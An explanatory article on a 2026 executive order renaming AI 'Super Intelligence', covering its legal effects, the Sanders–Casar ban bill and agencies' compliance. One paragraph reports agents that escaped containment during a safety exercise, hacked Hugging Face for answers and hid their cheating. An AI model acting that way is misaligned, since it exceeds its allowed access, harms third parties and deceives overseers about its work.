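On September 23, 2026, one day after Trump announced the new name, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Unlike the signatories of the 2025 appeal, they want a permanent ban. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

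The sponsors' original definition was much easier to meet. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office that accompanied the sponsors' September 3 announcement, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks AGI. The sponsors later changed the definition to a system that beats people in most domains, which is closer to the research meaning but still easier to satisfy than Bostrom's definition.

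| Text | Performance compared with people | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses the cleverest person | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | Outperforms everyone | A wide range of nonphysical tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
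| Sanders and Casar's summary, September 3, 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 23, 2026 | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks |
| Order 14434, September 29, 2026 | No comparison | Any prediction, recommendation or decision |

The rows for Sanders and Casar leave out their alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity. A system could pass that test by being extremely good at a few dangerous things, such as hacking and persuasion, even if it were poor at most other tasks.

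The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence if they show any one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists another, the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. This is the ability in step 3 of Good's argument, and the sponsors evidently want to stop the process before step 4.

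For other advanced systems, those whose training took 10<sup>25</sup> or more arithmetic operations, the bill has a pause instead of a ban. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Ten thousand chips that each do a quadrillion operations a second would take less than 12 days to reach that threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many operations as the threshold. After the pause, developers would need a charter from the department and its approval before releasing a system to the public.

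Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies nevertheless endorsed the bill. One, an OpenAI safety researcher, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred what he called a more measured approach.

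Reason mainly criticizes the ban because it would cover AI already in use. The sponsors announced that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on their list of banned traits. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that automate it. The criticism seems right about the frontier models, which means that a bill with "superintelligence" in its title would ban some systems that do not meet its own definition of the word.

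But even this broad ban leaves most AI alone, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If the bill used the order's definition of SI in place of its own definition of artificial superintelligence, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy any AI. A company that kept an old spam filter on its mail server could be committing a crime. According to Sanders's summary, the new department would supervise the "destruction" of superintelligence, which would then include most of the country's software. The pause and the charters would have nothing left to cover.

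No court would read the bill this way, because it contains its own definition, but the name could still mislead people in public debate. An opponent could truthfully say that the federal government uses "Super Intelligence" for email filters, and then ask why Sanders wants to jail people for superintelligence. Opponents could make the same misleading argument against other bills, such as a 2025 Senate proposal, reproduced on Congress.wiki, that would have officials prepare for the case in which artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

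Trump's claim that whoever wins SI "wins" also depends on the research meaning. Under the order's definition, every country with email already has SI, so no country can win it. His claim makes sense only if SI is something extremely powerful that nobody has built yet, which is what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

### Whether the systems of December 2026 qualify

The new name would be less misleading if the best current systems were superintelligent in the research sense. In mathematics, the case that they are is stronger than almost anyone expected a year ago. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is central to the study of how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP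 ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI the same month.

Generations of the cleverest people had tried and failed to solve these problems, so Good's phrase fits the results. But the results all come from one field, which is unusual because a computer can check a formal proof automatically. Developers can therefore train a model on enormous numbers of attempts and keep only the ones that work. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty doesn't provide such quick and certain feedback.

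People still contribute to much of the work at AI companies. According to Decrypt's report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google's production code by October, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Models also remain uneven on unfamiliar puzzles. People could solve every environment in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

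A system with even one such shortfall does not meet Good's definition. Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, but software engineering is too large a domain to be one of them. A system that greatly exceeded human programmers would not need their help with most changes. By either definition, the public models of December 2026 are not superintelligent.

Sanders and Casar's definition is harder to apply, because "human cognitive performance" could mean a typical person's or the best specialist's. For example, a model might beat a typical adult at 80 of 100 varied tasks but the leading expert at only 30. It would then exceed human performance in most tasks on the first reading but not on the second. A current frontier model could plausibly meet the definition if compared with a typical adult. The lower threshold of September 3 would probably have covered several models already on sale.

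Large teams of AI agents also somewhat resemble Bostrom's collective form. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Breaking into one company is far less than disempowering humanity, and the agents were trying to finish an assigned task, so the incident is better evidence that AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent.

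Prominent researchers who spoke about the subject in the autumn of 2026 mostly placed superintelligence in the near future:

- Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He has proposed a demanding test, which is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.
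- Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to a November report on the news site Digg. He therefore left a 35% chance that even this milestone, which comes well before superintelligence, would take longer.
- Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported.
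- Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said at the same event that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, while Hinton and Christiano were trying to alarm their listeners. Their agreement that the decisive step is still to come is more convincing because none of the four has an obvious motive to play down what current systems can do.

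However, outsiders can judge only public models. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. One of these unreleased models may be closer to the research definition of superintelligence than any public model.

"Super" is therefore premature but no longer absurd for the most capable systems, and wrong for the great majority of systems that the order renames.

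### Objections to the name, and replies

People who warn about superintelligence need a word for a machine that does not exist yet. If federal websites use nearly the same word for benefits software and weather models, readers will gradually associate the word with those systems. They may then think a warning that superintelligence could escape human control is about those systems too.

Nobody can hear the order's capital letters and space in speech, and reporters have already confused the spellings in print. Roll Call wrote that Trump would call AI "superintelligence", as one word, and Giella described the order as replacing AI with "SI or superintelligence". Cappelletti's article for the Associated Press does the reverse, quoting Sanders as asking whether people really want to develop "a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control. That is the research concept, but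 written as two words, as in the order. Casual readers are unlikely to do better than professional reporters writing about AI policy.

Other critics worry about how the name describes software that already exists. David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Barack Obama, argues that the language of AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence "and far too little on artifice" (Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*). Trump's change worsens that imbalance by removing "artificial", the one word that reminds people that somebody made the system. Sammons (2026), in *No, It’s Not “Super Intelligence”*, an opinion piece in the Catholic magazine Crisis, says Trump's renamings are usually fairly harmless but expects this one to do wide-ranging harm.

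The name could do harm. Suppose a benefits office sends a man a letter saying that Super Intelligence has flagged his claim as suspicious. The software may be a simple statistical model that wrongly flags 200 of every 10,000 honest claims. Its new name doesn't change that number, but it could make the man less willing to appeal. Researchers could test whether people defer more to software with a grander name. Until they do, the worry is reasonable but doesn't have much evidence behind it.

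Defenders of the name can reply that context usually shows which meaning a writer intends. Chemists and grocers use "organic" differently, for example, and few people confuse the two meanings. Confusion is even less likely in legal texts, because they define their terms. An agency that needs to discuss the research concept can apparently also write "artificial superintelligence", as Sanders and Casar do, since the order replaces only "artificial intelligence" and "AI". This reply works well for statutes and contracts, but less well for public debate. The two meanings of "organic" rarely appear together, while those of "superintelligence" appear in the same hearings and news stories, about the same companies.

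The word was also loosely defined before Trump adopted it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls it a "nebulous term without a clear-cut definition", and Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence shows how far a company can stretch it. But the older disagreements are about how far a system must exceed people, and at how many tasks. Even the sponsors' loosest version, from September 3, required a system to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Trump's order drops the comparison with people altogether, which is a much bigger change than adding another vague definition.

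Another reply is that the name may help those who want to draw attention to the risk. Officials who say "Super Intelligence" every day may find it harder to treat the technology as just another kind of software, and voters may ask who controls it. Trump gave this idea some support on December 4. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, in remarks that Giella quotes. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

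Familiarity could just as easily have the opposite effect. Someone who has used "Super Intelligence" for years to renew a passport without trouble could cite that experience to dismiss warnings that superintelligence is dangerous.

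## Whether the order changes statutes, contracts or the federal definition of AI

One of the two common readings of the order's legal effect is that only vocabulary changes. Stanciuc sums this up as "Same technology, same legal definition, but two new letters". A president cannot amend a statute, and Trump left existing contracts, grants and regulations unchanged, so it is hard to see what else could have changed on the day he signed.

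Wiley's lawyers write that the order "may have other ramifications" if federal terminology drifts away from the references to AI in international standards, industry practice, state laws, and companies' governance and compliance programs. They do not estimate a cost or give an example. Mismatched terms would presumably take up staff time, as people check whether two documents with different words cover the same software, and occasionally lead to an expensive mistake.

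The two readings are compatible, and Wiley's lawyers accept both, since they also write that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. The first reading is right about legal duties, and the second is a forecast that documents will be harder to use side by side. The most useful version of that forecast comes from Dickey, a privacy and AI lawyer at the firm Dykema, who expects organizations to work with both terms at once and warns that "AI" and "SI" may not always cover the same software.

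### The word and the definition in each kind of document

The word in a document and the definition behind that word can now come from different places.

| Document | Word in the text | Definition that governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | "Artificial intelligence" | The statute's own, or the ordinary meaning if it has none | Congress |
| Existing regulation | "Artificial intelligence" or "AI" | The regulation's own, within the limits of the statute behind it | The agency, usually after public comment; Congress |
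| New regulation | Probably "SI", unless the agency keeps the statute's term | The regulation's own, within the same limits | The agency, usually after public comment; Congress |
| Signed contract or grant | Usually "AI" | The document's own, or the meaning both sides evidently shared | Usually both sides, by amendment |
| New solicitation | "SI" | The solicitation's own, or most likely the order's | The agency, by amending the solicitation |
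| NIST guidance | "AI" in older documents, "SI" in new ones | NIST's own, in each document | NIST |

Federal law has more than one definition of AI. Trump's order uses the one in section 9401(3), but the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on agencies' use of AI, uses the one in section 238(g) of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. That definition lists five kinds of system, including any that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". The Office of Management and Budget used the same definition in its April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI.

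The 2022 law also has a narrower term, "artificial intelligence system", which excludes common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors. A grammar checker that learned from millions of sentences is SI under Trump's order, but the word processor that contains it is not an "artificial intelligence system" under the law. An official who replaces "AI" with "SI" in a summary of the law could therefore mislead readers about what the law covers, even though the law would not have changed.

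Other statutes do not define artificial intelligence. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, lists it among the ways to make a fake image. A court would give the term its ordinary meaning, and Trump's order would not bind the court. The term's exact meaning matters little in this act, because the list ends with a catch-all for any other technological means.

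Statutes also fix the names of bodies Congress has created, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. But Trump could choose the name of a new body to coordinate federal work on SI. *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Edwards, 2026) reported the body's formation on October 5.

The order leaves the wording and definitions in existing regulations unchanged. For example, a Treasury Department rule has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Its definition of AI repeats much of section 9401(3), with additions, instead of referring to the statute. The Treasury would have to amend the rule to change either the term or its scope.

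A new regulation's validity depends more on the authority Congress gave the agency than on the term the rule uses. If Congress lets an agency regulate "artificial intelligence" in medical devices, and the agency issues a rule on "SI" in those devices that covers more than the statute allows, a manufacturer can ask a court to strike down the excess. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, without deferring to the agency, so the new label would not help the agency defend the broader rule.

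The order also leaves signed contracts unchanged. Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, both sides must agree in writing to any change. An official's letter to a supplier about its "SI obligations" follows the order's instructions on correspondence, but it does not amend the contract.

Solicitations leave the most room for doubt because they are new documents that use the new term, and they often become part of a contract. If the agency does not define "Super Intelligence," readers would naturally turn to the order's definition. But according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, that definition holds only until a president or Congress acts otherwise. Trump can therefore change what the term means in agency documents without Congress, though he needs Congress to change what "artificial intelligence" means in a statute. Unless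 the contract fixes the meaning, a company could bid under one definition and perform the contract under another.

NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes guidance that companies follow voluntarily. Its main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, has its own definition of AI. This resembles the statutory definition but refers to "objectives" without requiring that people define them. NIST can revise the framework at any time and has begun using the new term in its communications.

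Guidance can still acquire legal force when another government's law relies on it. Texas's broad AI statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the latest version of a NIST document. The statute identifies the document by its title, which begins "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". If NIST published the next version as a "Super Intelligence" framework, a Texas court would very likely treat it as the same document, but a careful company would want its lawyers to check. Wiley's lawyers seem to have small, irritating costs like this in mind.

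International standards raise a similar problem. The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "artificial intelligence management system", a company's internal arrangements for developing and using AI responsibly. Outside auditors certify companies against it. If an agency asked bidders for a certified "SI management system", it would have to explain that it meant ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because nobody issues a certificate under the new name.

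### A supplier with three sets of wording

Suppose a Texas company sells software that helps a federal agency process benefit claims. One part is a model, trained on past claims, that predicts which new claims lack a necessary document. The other part is a single rule, written by a programmer, that sends back any form without a signature. The company also sells the software to private businesses in Texas.

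Three documents matter to it in December 2026:

- Its federal contract from March 2026 requires 30 days' notice before it adds any new "AI" feature.
- A December 2026 solicitation from the same agency requires bidders to disclose any "SI" in their products, and does not define the term.
- The Texas statute, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to "artificial intelligence" systems. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it lets the state attorney general demand information about a system after a complaint.

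The company's duty under the March contract has not changed. If it plans to add a second trained model in February 2027, it must give notice in January, even if every form on the agency's website now calls the model SI. The company cannot argue that "AI" no longer means anything to the government, and the agency cannot use the new name to demand notice of features the contract never covered.

The December solicitation is riskier. The company should disclose the trained model, because the order's definition plainly covers it. But an employee who knows the word "superintelligence" from the news might reasonably think the company's claims software doesn't contain any, and answer "no". The agency could then reject the bid, or end the contract if it found out later.

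A false answer could also bring a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly deceive the government to get paid. An honest misunderstanding is a defense, but the act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. An employee who never looked up what the agency meant by SI would struggle to claim an honest mistake.

The signature rule is a harder case because, like a spam filter that only follows a hand-typed list, it may or may not count as AI under section 9401(3), depending on how one reads the definition's second sentence. The company should ask the agency in writing before the deadline. Courts generally interpret a hidden ambiguity in a federal contract against the government, which wrote it, but they are much less likely to side with a bidder who saw an obvious ambiguity and only complained afterward. After so much publicity about the name, a judge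 might well regard an undefined "SI" as obviously ambiguous.

Texas law defines an AI system as one that, "for any explicit or implicit objective, infers from the inputs" how to produce its outputs. The trained model fits this definition, but the signature rule probably does not, because the programmer decided in advance what happens to each form. The company must therefore follow the Texas statute for the model, even if federal officials call it "super intelligence".

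Trump has tried to limit state AI laws through a separate order, number 14365 of December 2025, which aimed to replace them with a single national framework. Reed Smith's *Practical Impact of President Trump’s New Executive Order Curbing State AI Laws* explains that this order left state laws in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Lieberman (2025), in *AI executive order unlikely to reduce compliance burden in short term*, reached the same conclusion. Order 14434 concerns federal vocabulary, so it certainly cannot displace state laws either.

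All three documents cover the trained model, so the new name changes nothing for that model as long as the company understands the name. The documents may disagree about the signature rule, but that is because of their definitions, and they would still disagree if all three used the word "AI". In 2025, Texas lawmakers had already chosen a different definition from Congress's. This weakens the second reading somewhat, because much of the divergence that worries Wiley's lawyers is older than the order. The order mainly adds the chance that someone will misread the new word.

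A short clause in the new contract would remove most of the doubt:

> "Super Intelligence", "SI", "artificial intelligence" and "AI" all have the meaning that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) gave to "artificial intelligence" on the date of this contract. They do not include software that only follows rules written by people.

The first sentence makes the four terms interchangeable and fixes their meaning as of a set date, so neither Trump nor Congress can change the company's duties partway through the work by redefining a word. The second exempts the signature rule from disclosure. An agency that wants to know about hand-written rules could require the company to disclose them instead. The clause does not affect the Texas statute, because a contract cannot change state law.

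The company could handle its internal documents similarly. If it has 300 policies, questionnaires and templates, checking and editing each for ten minutes would take 50 hours. Adding one entry to a company glossary, explaining that federal documents may use "SI" for AI, would take a few minutes. Dickey likewise doesn't think the practical question is whether to change every reference to AI. But the glossary only works if the people who fill in federal forms know about it.

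### The Department of War precedent

Trump had already tried to rename the Department of Defense, which Congress had named. Executive Order 14347, which he signed on September 5, 2025, lets the department call itself the Department of War in official letters, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. The Secretary of Defense may likewise use the title Secretary of War.

That order provides that statutory references to the Department of Defense and its officers "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by law". Other agencies must accept the new titles unless this would create confusion about legal, statutory or international obligations. Trump also gave the department 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent, including any legislation required. He later gave Kratsios the same period to draft a definition of SI.

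The SI order goes further in that it requires agencies to replace the old term with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, whereas "Department of War" is an additional title that officials may use. An official can still write "Department of Defense", the department's legal name, in a press release, but using "artificial intelligence" there in most cases violates the president's order.

The order on SI also carries a greater risk of confusion. There is only one Department of Defense, so it is clear what "Department of War" refers to, and a contract under either name binds the same government. But "artificial intelligence" refers to a class of systems whose boundaries were unclear even before the renaming, and researchers already used the new name to mean something else. A rule against creating confusion about legal obligations, like the one in the 2025 order, would have been more useful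 here.

Congress had still not changed the Department of Defense's legal name in the fall of 2026. Supporters of Trump's new name had introduced bills to do so, but the annual defense act he signed in December 2025 kept the old one. In January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that using the secondary title would cost about $10 million if the department made modest changes, and up to $125 million if it made broad changes quickly. Renaming AI means replacing fewer signs and plaques, but it affects every agency instead of one.

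The precedent suggests that a new name can become routine in speeches and on websites while the law stays the same for a year or more. Changing the law may be a little harder for SI, because a bill could require Congress to decide which systems the name should cover, whereas renaming the department would only require it to decide whether it liked the new name.

### What a new statutory definition would change

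According to Edwards, Kratsios's proposal must consider whether a new definition should expand the current one or replace it, and must identify any "conforming amendments". These amendments change other laws to keep them consistent with a new one, and the effect of a new definition would depend heavily on them.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act relies most directly on the present definition. According to the notes that Counsel Stack reproduces, Congress originally applied the definition to "this division", meaning the whole act. The United States Code replaces that phrase with "this chapter", which suggests that the definition applies only to chapter 119. Under the original wording, it also covers 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which the act created outside that chapter to set out NIST's duties on AI standards.

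Changing the name alone would not reduce those duties, but a narrower definition would. If Congress replaced the present wording with "systems that exceed human experts at most cognitive tasks", NIST's mandate to develop a risk framework would no longer cover a bank's credit-scoring model or a hospital's software for reading X-rays. NIST might continue the work under its general powers, but it could no longer cite a specific instruction from Congress when it asked for money.

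The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 takes its definition of AI from section 9401. It also lists the technologies a National Science Foundation directorate should focus on, and the first item covers AI, machine learning, autonomy and related advances. Even a very narrow definition of AI would do little harm there, because research on an ordinary trained model would still qualify as machine learning.

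A change to section 9401(3) also might not automatically apply to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute that cites another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, without later amendments. Courts can depart from this rule if Congress evidently meant something else. If they applied it, the CHIPS and Science Act would keep the old definition of AI even after Congress replaced it in section 9401(3).

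Congress could avoid this by amending each law that borrows the definition. It would also have to decide what to do about section 238(g), which governs agencies' own use of AI and is not linked to section 9401(3). A bill that changed only section 9401(3) could leave the government with a new definition of SI for research and standards, an old one of AI for the programs in the 2022 act, and a third for the software agencies use themselves. That would create more divergence than Trump's order has, and the divergence would be within federal law itself.

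The outcome would not affect bills with their own definitions, such as Casar and Sanders's. Most signed contracts would not change either, but the new text would apply to any that define AI by reference to section 9401(3) "as amended". Trump could update his own orders, such as Order 14179, by signing a new order.

State laws would also remain in force under a new federal definition, since defining a term does not prohibit states from regulating what it describes. The definition would matter much more if Congress later passed a law to override state rules on "Super Intelligence". Under the present wording, such a law could override state rules on almost any predictive software, including the programs that employers use to sort job applications. If the definition were limited to frontier models, only state laws on the most advanced systems would be at risk, and the Texas supplier's claims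 software would stay under state law.

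## How agencies apply the new name and whether others must use it

The State Department began replacing "artificial intelligence" a week before Trump signed the order. Shortly after Trump's UN speech on September 22, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent an email titled "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI" to staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs. The bureau runs American missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. He asked them to replace the old term "in our documents and positions" and said that all remarks and press material would use "SI" from then on, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report.

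American representatives had a day to adapt before a Security Council meeting about AI on September 23, where they used "SI". The US mission's web page for Kratsios's speech, to which Wiley's lawyers link, still has "artificial intelligence" in its address, apparently because it repeats the meeting's title, which American diplomats can't change.

### The State Department's October cable

Four weeks after Drager's email, a cable extended the change to the whole department. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the change covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not legal language or historical records.

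Official titles are the most noticeable item on that list. An April 2025 budget office memorandum requires each large agency to have a Chief AI Officer. No statute sets that title, so the State Department can presumably change its officer's title to "Chief SI Officer".

The exception for legal language matters more at the State Department than at most agencies, because diplomats often cite texts that other governments helped write. In 2024, for example, the United States signed a Council of Europe treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. An American official who called it the "Framework Convention on Super Intelligence" would be getting the treaty's name wrong.

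The exception for historical records keeps them accurate. A 2023 cable about AI is evidence of what a diplomat wrote in 2023, and changing its wording would falsify the record.

Some everyday writing does not fit neatly into either exception. For example, if a foreign ministry asks about "artificial intelligence" in a letter, the American reply may need to quote the question. It is sensible to keep the quotation unchanged and write "SI" in the rest of the reply.

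### Uneven compliance elsewhere

By October 2, within three days of the order, NIST had posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications" to include the new term, according to lawyers at Wiley. The wording suggests that the change will be gradual, which makes sense for an agency with years of technical guidance on its website.

The Justice Department followed on October 6 with a memo from Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general. Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the memo applies to public communications, policy documents and other official records, and to court filings "when appropriate". Government lawyers need that flexibility because a prosecutor who charges someone with selling shares in a fake AI company has to quote the advertisements accurately, and jurors might think that "super intelligence"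 was a different product. Judges can keep writing "AI" in their rulings because the courts are not part of the executive branch.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, adopted the term for its own events. It scheduled a public discussion for November 9 on "machine‑understandable data and super intelligence (SI)", according to Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, also uses the term. He thinks SI could make markets more efficient but depends entirely on the quality of the data people feed into it, according to Bulusu (2026), in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*.

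The White House was slower to adopt the new name. On October 8, Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, found the old term on AI.gov, the administration's website about the technology, and on the site of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs. When a reporter asked the America.gov chatbot about AI, however, it replied that the executive branch uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", "not the older term you used".

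Those pages were weak evidence of defiance on October 8, only nine days after the order. A later report is stronger evidence: on December 6, Giella wrote that some federal agencies still used "AI", more than two months after Trump told them to stop. The White House had meanwhile launched several initiatives under the new name, including a competition for children.

Names of programs and offices may account for some of the delay:

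- The General Services Administration launched a service called USAi in August 2025, through which federal employees can use several companies' models. The old abbreviation is part of the brand, so changing it would mean renaming the service.
- The Defense Department created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and Congress has since assigned tasks to its head by title. The department could use another title in a speech, but it would still need the old one when it reported to Congress on those tasks.
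- The Energy Department has an easier job with its Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific research that Trump began in November 2025, because the name contains neither term.

Counting every federal page that contains "AI" would therefore exaggerate noncompliance. A fair count would include only documents that agencies wrote after September 29, and would exclude uses of the old term in quotations, statutory names and references to older documents. If an agency published 200 press releases about the technology after that date and 30 used the old term outside those exceptions, its failure rate would be 15%.

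### Other governments and the United Nations

Trump's hope that other countries will adopt the name faces a practical obstacle at the UN, where resolutions usually reuse wording that governments have already accepted. The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted without a vote in March 2024. To get "super intelligence" into a new resolution, American diplomats would have to persuade other countries to give up a term that the United States itself put forward.

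The European Union would find it even harder to accommodate them, because its AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply "AI systems", including American companies. European officials could hardly explain those duties without using the act's own terms.

Translation into Chinese also obscures the difference between the new name and the researchers' term "superintelligence". *特朗普称SEC将强制企业使用SI，此前他曾炮轰AI不准确* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), translates the new name as 超级智能, which is the title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Written Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, so the two terms look the same. A Chinese official who reads that Washington wants to "win" SI could easily take this as a plan to build superintelligence first.

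### Trump's claim that the term will become mandatory

On Saturday, November 28, Trump complained on Truth Social that Shannon Bream, the host of *Fox News Sunday*, kept saying "artificial". He asked for someone to explain the correct name to her and promised that Atkins, who he said shares his taste for "ACCURACY in language", "will soon be making that term mandatory". *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the post at length.

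Trump did not mention a rule, a vote or a statute. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately answered questions from The Hill, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026), which the site's newsroom produced with AI tools from other outlets' reporting. Anadolu Agency's *Trump says US market regulator will require 'super intelligence' label for AI* (2026) and Bramwell's *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (2026) rightly attribute the plan to Trump, not the SEC.

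The SEC is an odd choice because it has no authority over the words a television host uses. The Federal Communications Commission licenses broadcast stations, but its governing statute expressly withholds "the power of censorship".

In the post just before this one, Trump wrote that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal never said "Super Intelligence", "but that's OK", because the new name would win anyway. The two posts look more like irritation than a regulatory plan. Still, Drager's email went out within hours of the UN speech, so officials can turn Trump's remarks into instructions quickly.

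Trump had made a similar threat in an earlier post, which Cailian Press also describes. He promised to ban the term "artificial intelligence" from all relevant documents and everywhere else, but did not explain how.

The SEC has some power over the words public companies use with investors. The table combines the options Cailian Press describes with those Inquisitr takes from The Hill.

| Possible step | Effect on companies | Main obstacle |
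|---|---|---|
| The SEC uses "SI" in its own documents | None | None, since Trump's order already requires it |
| SEC staff issue guidance and ask companies that ignore it to explain themselves | Pressure, but no legal duty | A company can explain its wording and keep it |
| The SEC defines the term and treats confusingly similar terms as misleading | A risk of penalties for using the wrong term | The SEC would need evidence that "AI" confuses investors |
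| The SEC adopts a formal rule | A legal duty in the documents that the rule covers | Public comment, an analysis of costs and benefits, and lawsuits |

The third step has a precedent in accounting. A company may publish its own adjusted measure of profit in an SEC filing, but it may not give it a title confusingly similar to a standard one such as "net income". The rule works because investors rely on the precise meaning of "net income". They have not come to rely on a precise meaning of "Super Intelligence", and Trump wants to remove the term they already know, "artificial intelligence".

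A formal SEC rule would also need an economic justification. If, for example, 4,000 companies each spent 20 hours revising their filings at $300 an hour, the change would cost $24 million, and the SEC would have to explain what investors got in return. In 2011, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an SEC rule on shareholders' nominations for company boards because the agency had not adequately analyzed its economic effects.

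The new term could work against the SEC's enforcement against exaggerated AI claims. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the SEC accused them of exaggerating their use of AI. If a bank had to write that it detects fraud with "Super Intelligence", some investors would imagine a system far more capable than the ordinary statistical model it uses. The bank would need to add a definition to avoid misleading them, although the rule is meant to make language more accurate.

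### Why the order binds only the executive branch

Trump can tell executive officials which words to use because they work for him, but he has no such authority over private citizens. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president would likewise need a statute to make companies or journalists say "SI", and the First Amendment would limit what that statute could require.

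The order does not bind Congress either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can call an agency's software "AI" in its reports even if the agency itself calls it "SI" in its own documents.

Federal employees have little legal protection if they refuse to use the new name at work. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A NIST scientist therefore can't insist on using "AI" in an agency report, but the ruling does not cover a post on her personal account.

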